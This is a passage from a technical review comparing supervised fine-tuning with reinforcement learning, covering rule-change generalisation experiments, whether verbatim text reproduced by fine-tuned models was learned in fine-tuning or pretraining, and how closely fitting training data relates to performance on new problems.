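If every training prompt contains the same rule, the training loss does not favor a model that uses the rule over one that ignores it, because both can fit the examples equally well. Only a test with a different rule will distinguish them.

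A fixed habit doesn't fully explain the 1.3% score. The actions "forward" and "stop" are the same under both rules, so a model that merely kept using compass directions should get those steps right. The score may be so low partly because of how the task ends. In Chu and colleagues' environment, an episode stops once the model has used up its two attempts at a step, and the routes they print all begin with a turn. If the tests used the same limit, a model that failed the first turn would never have reached the steps it could do. The score therefore doesn't establish Lambert's conclusion that SFT destroyed the model's existing spatial reasoning.

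### The case for blaming SFT

Chu and colleagues considered whether their data were at fault. Their main SFT examples contained only correct first attempts, whereas the RL model could try again after a program marked its answer wrong. They therefore trained another SFT model on card games whose prompts included failed attempts and the program's feedback. It still got worse under the changed rule, and they attribute the memorisation to "the fundamental nature of SFT training". The experiment rules out the lack of failed attempts as the cause, but the most obvious fault in the data remains, because the face cards kept the same values in the new examples and a model could still ignore the rule and answer correctly in training.

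Chu and colleagues also trained the model on black cards and tested it on red ones. RL raised its score from 23.6% to 41.2%, and SFT lowered it to 13.7%. These results are harder to attribute to a fixed rule, because the rule stayed the same. However, SFT also had trouble teaching the image version of the game in the first place. In the rule-change experiment, they tried ten further SFT settings on that version, and none showed a rising trend beyond 30%, even under the training rule.

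They also trained the model on routes in New York and tested it in cities around the world, where RL raised its success rate from 16.7% to 77.8% and SFT lowered it to 11.1%. The test has only 18 routes, so RL took the model from three successes to fourteen, while the decline under SFT was a single route.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect RL to copy less. The SFT loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution of the training responses. Lambert shows that RL has a different target if it includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model before RL:

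target(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here reference(y) is the probability of response y under the reference model, r(y) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives one correct wording a probability of 30%, another correct wording 10%, and wrong answers 60%. If correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and β is 0.5, the target probabilities are 62%, 21% and 17%. Both correct wordings become more likely, and the first remains three times as likely as the second. SFT on an example with the second wording would push the probability of that wording towards 100% and make the first less likely.

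This explains why RL doesn't have to favour one person's phrasing. It doesn't explain why SFT should make a model ignore the rules in its prompt. Many RL recipes also now leave out the penalty. RL doesn't prevent a model from storing its training data either, since researchers have recovered training questions word for word from a model trained only with RL after pretraining.

One of Chu and colleagues' results suggests that RL mostly preserved an ability the model already had. They applied RL to a checkpoint that SFT had overfitted so badly that it got fewer than 1% of navigation steps right under the changed rule. RL did not restore its performance, and the model kept following the training rule. This is unsurprising, because the reward was also based on the training rule, so the model earned full reward by following it. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) similarly argues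 that many comparisons of SFT and RL measure whether a model keeps its existing abilities, not whether it gains new ones.

### Changing the prompts and the demonstrations

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) blame the fixed prompts. They repeated the card game in text with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts called the four moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", while the test prompts used new names, such as the numbers 1 to 4.

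After ordinary SFT, Llama solved 92% of puzzles with the original names and none with the new ones. To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a "fake" test in which the prompt gave the new names but the scoring program accepted only the old ones. Llama solved 90% of these puzzles, so it could still do them but kept writing "up" where the prompt required "1". The card game showed the same pattern. Llama solved 71% of hands under the training rule, 0% when face cards counted as 5, and 68% in the fake version. Qwen was an exception in the card game, solving 23% to 25% of hands under two new rules but only 1% in the fake version, so a fixed habit alone can't explain its results.

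Lin and colleagues then changed the training data in two ways. First, they varied the prompts. In each Sokoban example they named the moves with four random words and explained the words in the prompt, and in the card game they used several values for the face cards. Second, they replaced bare answers with worked solutions to improve the demonstrations. For each problem they sampled 16 solutions from a Qwen3 8B model they had trained on the task with RL, and kept the correct ones.

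These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B. The hard Sokoban puzzles have a larger grid and a second box, and the last column uses the same card values as Chu and colleagues' test:

| Training | Sokoban: original names | Sokoban: moves numbered | Sokoban: hard puzzles | Cards: training rule | Cards: all face cards 5 | Cards: 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, fixed prompts | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 23% | 6% |
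| Answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 78% | 71% | 7% |
| Worked solutions, fixed prompts | 100% | 80% | 28% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Worked solutions, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| RL | 90% | 69% | 10% | 93% | 80% | 80% |

Varying the prompts raised accuracy with numbered moves from 0% to 89%, without changing the loss or using RL. This is strong evidence that fixed prompts caused that failure.

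Varied prompts barely helped with the rule change that started the dispute, in which face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy rose from 6% to 7%, and Llama's rose from 0% to 6%. Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported, but in the card game they do so only when the model also trains on worked solutions. This is probably because Chu and colleagues' test requires the model both to apply a new rule and to calculate with numbers above 10, which never appeared in training.

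Fixed prompts don't always make a model fail completely either. After training on worked solutions with fixed prompts, Qwen still solved 80% of the Sokoban puzzles with numbered moves and Llama solved 43%, compared with 69% and 28% after RL. Perhaps a model that writes out its reasoning is more likely to restate the rule from the prompt before applying it, though Lin and colleagues didn't test this. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), cites several other studies in which models generalised poorly after SFT without worked reasoning.

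The claim that SFT matches or beats RL is less secure. The worked solutions came from a model trained with RL on the same task, so the SFT results depended partly on RL. The RL baseline was also weak in places. Llama solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles after RL even with the original names, so its poor results on the variants are little evidence about generalisation. Lin and colleagues also reported results from the checkpoint with the best average over these same tests. Accuracy under new rules usually rose briefly during ordinary SFT and then collapsed, so a developer without the test problems wouldn't know when to stop training.

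### Giving SFT as many solutions as RL

RL usually trains on several attempts at each question, while an SFT set often has one response per question. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference explains RL's advantage. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 17,000 maths questions and tested it on twelve benchmarks in other subjects, including science, planning and common sense.

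Their RL run made eight attempts per question. For SFT they took responses from two sources. One was Qwen3 14B, a larger model, and the other was the finished RL model, which had started from the same base model as the SFT runs. With one correct response per question, each source supplied about 15,000 examples. The researchers then enlarged the SFT sets to match what RL had used. Matching the number of correct attempts took 39,623 examples, and matching all attempts took another 98,641 with wrong final answers. These are the average scores on the twelve benchmarks:

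| Training | One correct response per question | As many attempts as RL |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Qwen3 14B's responses | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL model's responses | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| SFT on 90% RL model, 10% Qwen3 14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

The base model scored 33.8 and the RL model scored 43.8. With one response per question, the best mixture took 70% of its responses from the RL model and scored 40.1. Matching only the correct attempts brought SFT's score to slightly below RL's, and adding the wrong attempts removed the remaining difference.

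Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise even better than RL. SFT's lead of 0.6 points is about the size of its standard error, so the results are better described as a tie. The standard errors also leave out variation between training runs, which the researchers didn't measure. On a second model, Qwen3 8B, the best mixture scored 42.6 against 42.5 for RL. This time the best mixture was half and half, so a developer would have to find the right proportions by trial.

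Which model wrote the training data mattered more than the table's last row suggests. When Hou and colleagues matched all attempts but took them only from Qwen3 14B, SFT remained 7.1 points behind RL. More data closed the gap only when most of it came from a model already trained with RL. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on what another copy of the model learned through RL, but not that SFT could have taught it alone.

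Two closely related benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, also account for 6.3 of the 8.9 points in the original gap between the RL model and the SFT model trained on one Qwen3 14B response per question. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the RL model scored 45.7 and the SFT model scored 1.1. Random guessing would score higher than 1.1, so the SFT model was probably failing to answer in a form that the scoring program could read. Losing a required answer format is a real failure, but a different one from being unable to reason outside maths.

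### Why more attempts help

A larger SFT set takes more computation to train on, so Hou and colleagues checked whether computation explained the improvement. They trained on smaller sets for more epochs, keeping total computation roughly constant, and scores outside maths fell. Adding different responses to the same question therefore helped more than repeating the same responses.

Their explanation is that additional attempts include unusual methods. A language model labelled the methods in each solution and found 138, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction. Counting only methods that appeared at least 100 times, the RL model's solutions covered 101 of them with one response per question and 132 with eight. When the researchers removed solutions that used rare methods and trained a new model on the rest, it used such methods less often on MMLU-Pro (455 times instead of 550)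 and reached the right answer with them less often (40 instead of 108). These counts show that the model picks up rare methods from its examples, but not how much those methods add to its overall score.

Hou and colleagues show the same thing in a simplified mathematical model, where each question has K correct answers, each standing for a method. One answer is common in the SFT data and the others are rare. They prove that after SFT, the language model can handle new problems that need a given method if that method makes up at least 1/log K of the data. If the share is 1/K or less, it answers those problems correctly at most half the time. RL learns all K answers equally. This fits the SFT loss, which tends to match frequencies in the data. However, the RL in this proof credits every correct answer in proportion to its probability, without having to sample it first, whereas real RL can't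 reward a method that the language model never tries.

Wrong attempts were useful even though the SFT loss makes every token in them more probable, probably because most of their steps were sound. Two language models judged the intermediate reasoning in samples of 10,000 wrong attempts from each source, and rated 91% and 82% of it as correct or mostly correct. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong attempts with correct ones barely changed the average score, from 43.7 to 43.4.

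### Loss, authorship and prompts

Comparisons of SFT with RL usually change the loss and the author of the responses together. An expert, a program or another model writes the SFT responses, while an RL model learns from its own. The variety of the prompts can then decide whether either difference has any visible effect. The main comparisons vary these factors as follows:

| Comparison | Loss | Author of responses | Prompts |
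|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues: SFT or RL | Changes | Changes | Same rule |
| Lin and colleagues: fixed or varied prompts, with bare answers | Same | Same | Change |
| Lin and colleagues: bare answers or worked solutions | Same | Changes, and adds reasoning | Same |
| Hou and colleagues: Qwen3 14B's or RL model's responses | Same | Changes | Same |
| Hou and colleagues: SFT on all of the RL model's responses, or RL | Changes | Nearly the same | Same |

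The models that Chu and colleagues compared also differed in the feedback they received. The RL model gained only 0.5 points under the changed card rule when it had one attempt per hand in training, but 6.0 points when it had ten and the program reported each error. This resembles the decision-sampling account, in which RL teaches a model when to reject an answer, except that here the program detected the errors.

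Several studies point to who wrote the training data as the main cause. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap between SFT and RL primarily to RL's use of on-policy data, which is text the model generated itself. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) more cautiously suggests that the data may matter as well as the loss. Lambert describes a more direct test by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who separated the effect of on-policy data from that of RL's other distinctive feature, updates that make wrong answers less likely. On-policy data accounted for the whole difference between SFT and RL, and the updates against wrong answers had no discernible effect. Lambert's explanation is that a model already gives its own text a fairly high probability, so training on it changes the model less.

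Even text that a model generated itself may have to be recent. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) used SFT to shorten a model's reasoning, keeping the loss the same throughout. The reasoning became much shorter without losing accuracy when the model continually generated new training responses, but only slightly shorter and substantially less accurate when it trained on fixed sets of responses. The experiment didn't test new rules or subjects, so it supports the general importance of on-policy data more than any particular explanation of Chu and colleagues' results.

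The loss still matters when training on responses that the model being trained did not write. For example, Wu and colleagues' reweighted loss did much better than the standard loss on the same maths solutions. Hou and colleagues found that SFT and RL nearly tied when the responses came from a closely related model, which suggests that the choice between them matters much less in that case. A plausible reason is that such responses contain fewer tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, and Wu and colleagues' two losses differ most on those tokens.

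Neither the training method nor the data explains the whole effect. Fixed prompts let a model ignore the rule without raising its training loss. Whether the model does so depends on the training method, because Chu and colleagues' RL model was trained with the same fixed rule and still improved when the rule changed.

### What a cleaner comparison would need

Hou and colleagues' SFT models learned from the outputs of a finished RL model, while the RL model learned from its own early and often mistaken attempts. To isolate the effect of the loss function, a researcher could have one model generate several answers to each question, then train one copy of it on the correct answers with SFT and another on all the answers with RL. The researcher would have to generate new answers equally often for both copies.

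A researcher could isolate the effect of authorship by keeping the SFT loss and the questions the same, and comparing training on the model's own correct answers with training on correct answers by a person or another model. Both sets of answers should be similar in length and either include worked reasoning or leave it out. The researcher could isolate the effect of prompt variety by comparing training with one rule to training with many. This comparison should include RL, since none of these studies compares RL on fixed prompts with RL on varied ones. Testing each combination of authorship and prompt variety would also show whether varied prompts help less when a model learns from its own text.

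Each version would need several training runs, a learning rate chosen for it, and checkpoints chosen using problems outside the final test. The final test should change the rule without requiring unfamiliar arithmetic. Lin and colleagues' fake test would then show whether a failing model has lost the ability to do the task or is just following the old rule.

None of these comparisons measured how much text the models copied. Researchers could search the models' outputs for close matches to the training responses, using a held-out half of the data as the baseline. This would show whether the models that keep following an old rule are also the ones that repeat their training examples.

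## Whether the text was learned in fine-tuning or was already in the model

A fine-tuned model that outputs a response from its fine-tuning set may have learned that response somewhere else. The household-tips model's answer about red wine could have four origins. The model could have learned it in fine-tuning. A website could have published the same words before pretraining, so that the base model could already recite them. The model could have partly memorized the text in pretraining, and fine-tuning could then have made it more probable. Or the model could have put the answer together from similar tips without training on that exact wording.

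Definitions of memorisation often don't distinguish text learned in fine-tuning from text already in the model. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025), which tested LoRA, counted a text as memorised by the fine-tuned model if it appeared in the fine-tuning data and an attacker could extract it. A famous quotation that met both conditions would count as memorised even if the base model could already complete it.

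Fine-tuning data can overlap with data from earlier training. *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) reports that a base model may have strongly memorised programming examples before it is fine-tuned on them. In OLMo 2, SFT examples were more likely to reappear if similar text had occurred in earlier training. Before a model is fine-tuned, Borkar and colleagues try to predict which texts it will memorise, using features of the base model and the results of a single earlier fine-tuning run.

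### Fine-tuning on one author and reciting others

Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text that the fine-tuning set doesn't contain. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand summaries of Haruki Murakami's novels into prose. When tested on 51 books by 32 other authors, none of which were in the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced long passages from many of them. The longest, from *The Hunger Games*, was 467 words long. Before fine-tuning, the longest passage that GPT-4o copied from any of the study's 81 test books was 26 words.

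The choice of Murakami made little difference. Five other pairs of training and test authors gave similar results, and so did fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain. Fine-tuning on the same number of synthetic stories had a much smaller effect. These are the results for Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, where coverage is the share of the book's words that fall within a match of at least five words:

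| Model | Fine-tuned on | Coverage | Longest passage | Passages over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Murakami | 72.3% | 425 words | 551 |
| GPT-4o | Synthetic stories | 19.4% | 18 words | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Murakami | 70.8% | 326 words | 589 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Synthetic stories | 28.2% | 64 words | 26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Murakami | 50.6% | 244 words | 142 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Synthetic stories | 20.3% | 90 words | 11 |

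Liu and colleagues describe extraction after synthetic fine-tuning as near zero. That is fair for long passages from GPT-4o, but the other two models still produced a few such passages.

A model fine-tuned on Murakami reproduced 425 consecutive words of Atwood, which it must have stored before fine-tuning because it couldn't have learned them from Murakami. Other results also suggest that the text came from pretraining. The amount of text reproduced depended mainly on the book being tested. Models from three companies reproduced the most text from largely the same books (the correlations were at least 0.90), and they reproduced more of the books that had more ratings on Goodreads. Both patterns would follow if popular books appeared many times in all three companies' pretraining data.

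The most direct evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta has released both the base and instruction-tuned models. The base model reached 92.0% coverage and produced up to 2,680 words of a book. Instruction tuning reduced coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and further fine-tuning brought it back up to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Instruction tuning had made the text much less likely to appear but had not removed it from the weights.

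This result also shows that comparing a model's output before and after fine-tuning can mislead a developer. If a model recited *The Handmaid's Tale* only after being fine-tuned on a set that included it, the model would probably have learned the book before fine-tuning, although the developer would naturally conclude that it had learned the book in fine-tuning.

It is less clear why fine-tuning on real novels leads models to reproduce stored text, while fine-tuning on synthetic stories mostly doesn't. If a model has already stored parts of Woolf's novels, reciting them is an easy way to lower the training loss, so fine-tuning on them may encourage recitation in general. Synthetic stories are new, so the model has nothing to recite. But they also differ from published novels in style, and training on literary prose might by itself make recitation more likely. Fine-tuning on novels published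 after the models were pretrained would separate these explanations.

### How much of the books came out

The paper's best-known claim, that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much less secure. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that a five-word match is far too short. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could occur in any novel, and researchers usually require fifty tokens, about 37 words. The models also wrote about a hundred times as much text as each book contains, which gave short matches many chances to occur. In 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no output copied more than 20 consecutive words of the passage its prompt described.

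Cooper's other main objection is that the prompts may give away some of the text, since a summary supplies the characters, the events and their order. In an invented example, the summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam, who decide to go down to the marsh. A capable model might well write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". If the book contains the same eight words, they count as memorised. The scoring program discards runs of five words that also appear in the summary, but this sentence and the summary have no such run in common.

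In one of two checks added in a later version of the paper, Liu and colleagues compared 30 books with text that the models had written about unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1%, against 35.2% for models fine-tuned on the same author and 48.5% for models fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on another author's book. Some coverage therefore arises by chance, but not most of it. However, the prompts in this check described the wrong book, so they couldn't reveal names and events from the book being compared. As a better control, Cooper proposes running the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained.

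The other check measured the overlap between each summary and its passage. This overlap had almost no correlation with the length of the longest copied passage (below 0.09 on every measure), so the summaries probably don't explain the long copies. GPT-4o also often reproduced a different part of the book from the one summarized in the prompt. Such passages made up 39.9% of its copies longer than 20 words, and a summary of one scene is unlikely to reveal the wording of another.

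Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine and that fine-tuning can reveal text from earlier training. Cooper's co-authors had previously made ChatGPT output pieces of *New York Times* articles by fine-tuning it. There is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can release stored text, but the coverage figures do not reliably measure how much of a book a model has stored.

### Completing text after its removal

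Researchers who find a long exact match between a model's output and a text usually assume that the model trained on that text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* tested this assumption by removing texts from the training data and pretraining again. The researchers first pretrained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then collected fifty-token sequences whose second half the model reproduced exactly when given the first half. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 such sequences.

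The researchers removed every exact copy of these sequences from the data and pretrained a new model from scratch. It still completed about 40% of them. One of the completed sequences was the opening of the US Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" inserted after "all men". Removing that version presumably left many ordinary copies of the Declaration in the data. The researchers searched for the sources of a random sample of the completed sequences and found near-duplicates of every one.

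They also tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of training text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target sequence. The new model completed only about 1% of the sequences, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had produced a distinctive passage without closely similar text in its training data. So the experiment doesn't undermine the conclusion that a model which reproduces 400 words of a novel must have trained on some version of them.

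The experiment undermines a common definition of training-set membership. Under an n-gram definition, a text is a member of the set if it shares n consecutive tokens with any training document. Llama 3's developers used eight tokens when checking for test questions in their training data, and GPT-4's developers used a similar rule of fifty characters. When n is fifty tokens, the model could complete about 40% of the sequences in the experiment even though the definition counts them as non-members.

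### Why fragments are enough

The same researchers then tried to produce this effect on purpose in fine-tuning. They took short texts that were too recent for the models' pretraining, such as part of a Google blog post about a quantum chip, and made up to 2,000 garbled copies of each. One method replaced tokens at different positions with random ones. Applied to a six-word instruction, "Blot the stain with cold water", it might give:

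- Blot the ladder with cold Tuesday
- Blot orange stain with seven water
- Under the stain piano cold water

No copy contains three consecutive words of the original, so under a definition with n = 3 the instruction is not in the training set. But each original word appears in its original position in two of the three copies, while the random words differ every time. Training therefore raises the probability of the original word at each position more than that of any other word. The same effect explains why models could still learn from maths solutions in which 70% of the digits were random.

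Even a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters completed one text exactly after training on copies in which about half the tokens were random. In another test, a larger model needed only a few dozen training steps. But when each example contained only a 25-token piece of the text, surrounded by random tokens, the models mostly failed to join the pieces.

No value of n solves the problem. A large n misses garbled copies and near-duplicates, while a very small one counts almost every English text as a member of the training set. The researchers argue that any definition based only on overlap ignores how the data was prepared, even though nobody could have made the garbled copies without the original.

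Whether a search finds where a model learned something also depends on how strictly it matches text. Liu and colleagues looked for their longest extracted passages in two large collections of web text. About 90% of those over 150 words were missing when case and punctuation had to match, but only about 13% were missing when the search ignored them. In SFT, failing to find an exact match likewise doesn't rule out fine-tuning as the source. A model could combine several versions of a maths problem from the fine-tuning set into one that isn't in the set.

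### Abilities that remain after fine-tuning

An earlier study, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2024), found that fine-tuning can hide abilities without removing them. It mainly used small transformers and artificial tasks, so the researchers knew exactly what each model had learned before fine-tuning. One model learned in pretraining to count how often the letter "a" occurs in a string, and was then fine-tuned to count "b". In one version of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could keep counting "a" and add one.

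The model seems to have done much the same. A simple classifier could still determine the number of "a"s from the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, the model's accuracy at counting "a" recovered and its accuracy at counting "b" fell. They call such a small addition a "wrapper" around the older ability.

They found something similar in models that wrote short English stories. They pretrained the models on stories that included plot twists, then fine-tuned them on data meant to stop them from writing twists. In one version of the experiment, 12% of a model's stories still had a twist after this fine-tuning. Thirty steps of training on twists raised the share to 56%. A model pretrained without twists also started at 12%, but thirty steps raised its share only to 31%. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from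 a very small sample of stories.

In Llama 3.1, a much larger model, instruction tuning suppressed stored passages that later fine-tuning recovered, which extends the finding from abilities to text. The recovery was incomplete, so some of the text may have been lost. Jain and colleagues also found limits in their own models, which they fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate. At the higher rate, some of the older ability became harder to detect when it was of little use for the new task.

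Fine-tuning can also add content that is new to the model, such as the recent news events that Raghavendra and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B. The wrapper description and the superficial alignment hypothesis therefore fit fine-tuning well when the model learned most of what the new task requires in pretraining, but poorly when the examples contain new facts.

### Controls that separate the sources

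The easiest control is to test the base model. A researcher gives it the opening of the suspected response and measures the probability of the rest. The researcher does this both with and without the chat template, because the base model may have stored the text as an ordinary web page. The model must be the true base model, since a researcher who tested only the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 would have greatly underestimated how much of the books was in the weights.

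If the base model gives each token of the fifty-token household response a probability of 80%, and fine-tuning raises this to 90%, fine-tuning has added less than 9 bits of information, far below the 92 bits in the earlier example. But even a large increase could mean that fine-tuning made the model more likely to output text it had already stored, so this test is more convincing when it suggests the text was learned in pretraining than when it suggests fine-tuning.

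Altered or invented facts give clearer evidence that a model learned something in fine-tuning. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of the model on a version of the red-wine example in which the salt stays on for 47 minutes, and another copy on a version with 83 minutes. If each copy later gives the number it was trained on, it must have learned that number in fine-tuning, although the rest of the sentence could still come from pretraining. To test the whole passage, the researcher could use a text written after pretraining. A negative result is weaker evidence, because models often fail to learn arbitrary details, as GPT-2 did with the planted six-digit number.

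The third control is to fine-tune the base model again without the example and compare the two fine-tuned models. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) notes that this kind of comparison, a measure of counterfactual memorisation, helps to distinguish what a model memorised in fine-tuning from what it memorised in pretraining. The researcher also has to remove near-duplicates of the example, or the model may reconstruct it from them. The rest of the fine-tuning set should stay the same, so that it has the same effect on how much pretraining text each model reproduces. The Murakami experiment is in effect a test of this kind for *The Handmaid's Tale*, because the models reproduced text from the book after fine-tuning that had left it out.

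If a text appears in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data, a researcher would have to train four models to measure what each stage contributes: one with the text in both stages, one with it only in pretraining, one with it only in fine-tuning, and one with it in neither. The researcher would have to pretrain at least twice, once with the text and once without it, which is feasible for models of one or two billion parameters but very expensive for one as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

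## Whether closely fitting the training set harms performance on new problems

Machine-learning textbooks warn against overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. The usual sign is that loss rises on held-out examples while still falling on the training set. If fitting the training set closely had this effect in SFT, stopping earlier would both reduce copying and improve generalisation. Some fine-tuning experiments support this view, but in others, models did best on new problems once they could predict nearly every token of their training set.

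### Many passes over a few long solutions

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared repeating a small training set with using a larger one. They fine-tuned three base models on reasoning traces of up to 10,000 tokens covering maths, programming, instruction following and general conversation. One copy of each model trained for one epoch on 51,200 examples. Other copies trained on smaller sets for more epochs, down to 400 examples for 128 epochs, so that every copy received 51,200 weight updates.

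The test problems came from two years of AIME, a maths competition, and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives average accuracy on these problems. The figures in brackets are token accuracy, the share of training tokens that the model ranked first when given the correct preceding tokens:

| Epochs × examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% (75.7%) | 15.0% (76.6%) | 8.4% (76.6%) |
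| 4 × 12,800 | 27.6% (84.1%) | 25.4% (84.2%) | 21.8% (88.5%) |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5% (92.2%) | 33.4% (91.6%) | 29.1% (96.1%) |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5% (98.0%) | 37.6% (97.7%) | 25.7% (99.9%) |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8% (100%) | 36.2% (100%) | 22.9% (100%) |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% (100%) | 30.4% (100%) | 12.4% (100%) |

Olmo was more than twice as accurate after training for 16 epochs on 3,200 examples as after one epoch on 51,200. On GPQA alone, its accuracy was 34.0%, compared with 11.5% for the single epoch. The researchers had chosen the learning rate that worked best for a single epoch, so the comparison probably didn't favour repetition.

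Olmo's improvement levelled off at about the point where it could predict all its training tokens. Kopiczko and colleagues recommend using token accuracy to decide when to stop training. They describe the plateau as consistent across settings, but the Qwen models got worse with further epochs. The smaller Qwen model lost more than half its peak accuracy, although after 128 epochs on 400 examples it still did better than after one epoch on the full set.

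The researchers looked for but did not find a "definitive causal mechanism". Repetition probably helped in part by teaching the models to finish their responses. After one epoch, models ended only 24% of their responses before the limit of 30,000 tokens, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. A response that never reaches a final answer can't be correct, so the one-epoch models could hardly have scored above 24% however well they reasoned. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning a format. The researchers also suggest that repetition brings out abilities the base model already had. In a smaller experiment, training on traces with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on traces with right ones, which would be surprising if the models were learning mainly from the answers.

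*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found the same advantage in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model scored 61.7% on AIME 2024 and 59.9% on GPQA after eight epochs on 2,500 maths examples, compared with 48.0% and 46.8% after one epoch on 20,000. Eight epochs on all 20,000 produced higher scores of 66.0% and 63.3%, though each update used eight times as many examples. More varied examples therefore still seem to help when the number of epochs is the same. Accuracy on several tests outside maths fell early in training and recovered later, so a developer who stopped after one epoch could have concluded that SFT generalises badly. Performance clearly suffered mainly when training ran for sixteen epochs at a high learning rate that never decreased.

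### Predicting training tokens and repeating them

Token accuracy of 98% doesn't mean a model recites 98% of its examples. As in Li, Wu and colleagues' test, even rare errors add up over a long response. If errors fell at random, the model would produce a thousand tokens without an error only about once in 600 million attempts. At 100% accuracy, greedy decoding would reproduce the whole trace, but only in answer to the training prompt. The AIME and GPQA problems were new prompts, and Kopiczko and colleagues did not measure how much training text the models' answers contained.

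In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional memorisation, where the loss on an example stays low as training continues on other data, from extractive memorisation, where the model can output the example word for word. They trained small models from scratch on repeated maths data. Accuracy on new problems rose for dozens of epochs before it fell, and peaked later when more unrelated text separated the repetitions.

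Held-out loss is also a poor guide to whether answers are getting better. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, it rose substantially while Olmo's accuracy improved. The loss depends on the probability the model assigns to one particular held-out response, and a correct solution can use quite different wording. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) adds a reason from pretraining experiments with multiple-choice tests. A choice between options depends only on which is more probable. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 20% and a wrong one 10%, and after more training gives them 2% and 0.1%. The loss on the right option has risen from 1.6 to 3.9, but that option is now twenty times as probable as the wrong one, instead of twice.

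### Accuracy before the model copies the solution

Two models can fit their training set almost perfectly and still perform very differently on new problems. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, looked for an explanation in what each model could do before it started copying the training solutions. One of their training problems is to find how many clips Natalia sold in total, given that she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. A model that answers 72 in its own words has probably worked out the answer, whereas one that repeats the training solution word for word may only have memorized it.

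They detect copying by the perplexity of the training solution y, which has n tokens, given the question x:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · log p(y | x))

A perplexity of 1 means that the model assigns a probability of 100% to every token, and 1.1 corresponds to a typical token probability of 91%. An example counts as memorised once its perplexity falls to a chosen threshold. Pre-memorisation accuracy is the model's best accuracy on the example in any epoch while perplexity was still above that threshold, or its current accuracy if that is lower.

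Here is an invented case with a threshold of 1.5. Each cell gives the share of sampled answers that are right, then the perplexity of the training solution:

| Training problem | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 2.4 | 80%, 1.8 | 100%, 1.1 |
| B | 10%, 2.6 | 20%, 1.9 | 100%, 1.1 |

By epoch 3, the model answers problems A and B correctly every time, but it has memorised both solutions, so only the first two epochs count towards its pre-memorisation accuracy. That accuracy is 80% on A and 20% on B. The researchers would expect an accuracy of roughly 50%, the average of the two, on new problems.

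The researchers tested the measure on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with two sets of maths problems, varying the learning rate, the number of epochs and the size of the dataset. The measure explained between 88% and 97% of the variation in test accuracy. They chose the threshold that gave the best prediction, which makes the fit look better. But a threshold set on one to three training runs also worked on other runs with the same model and dataset.

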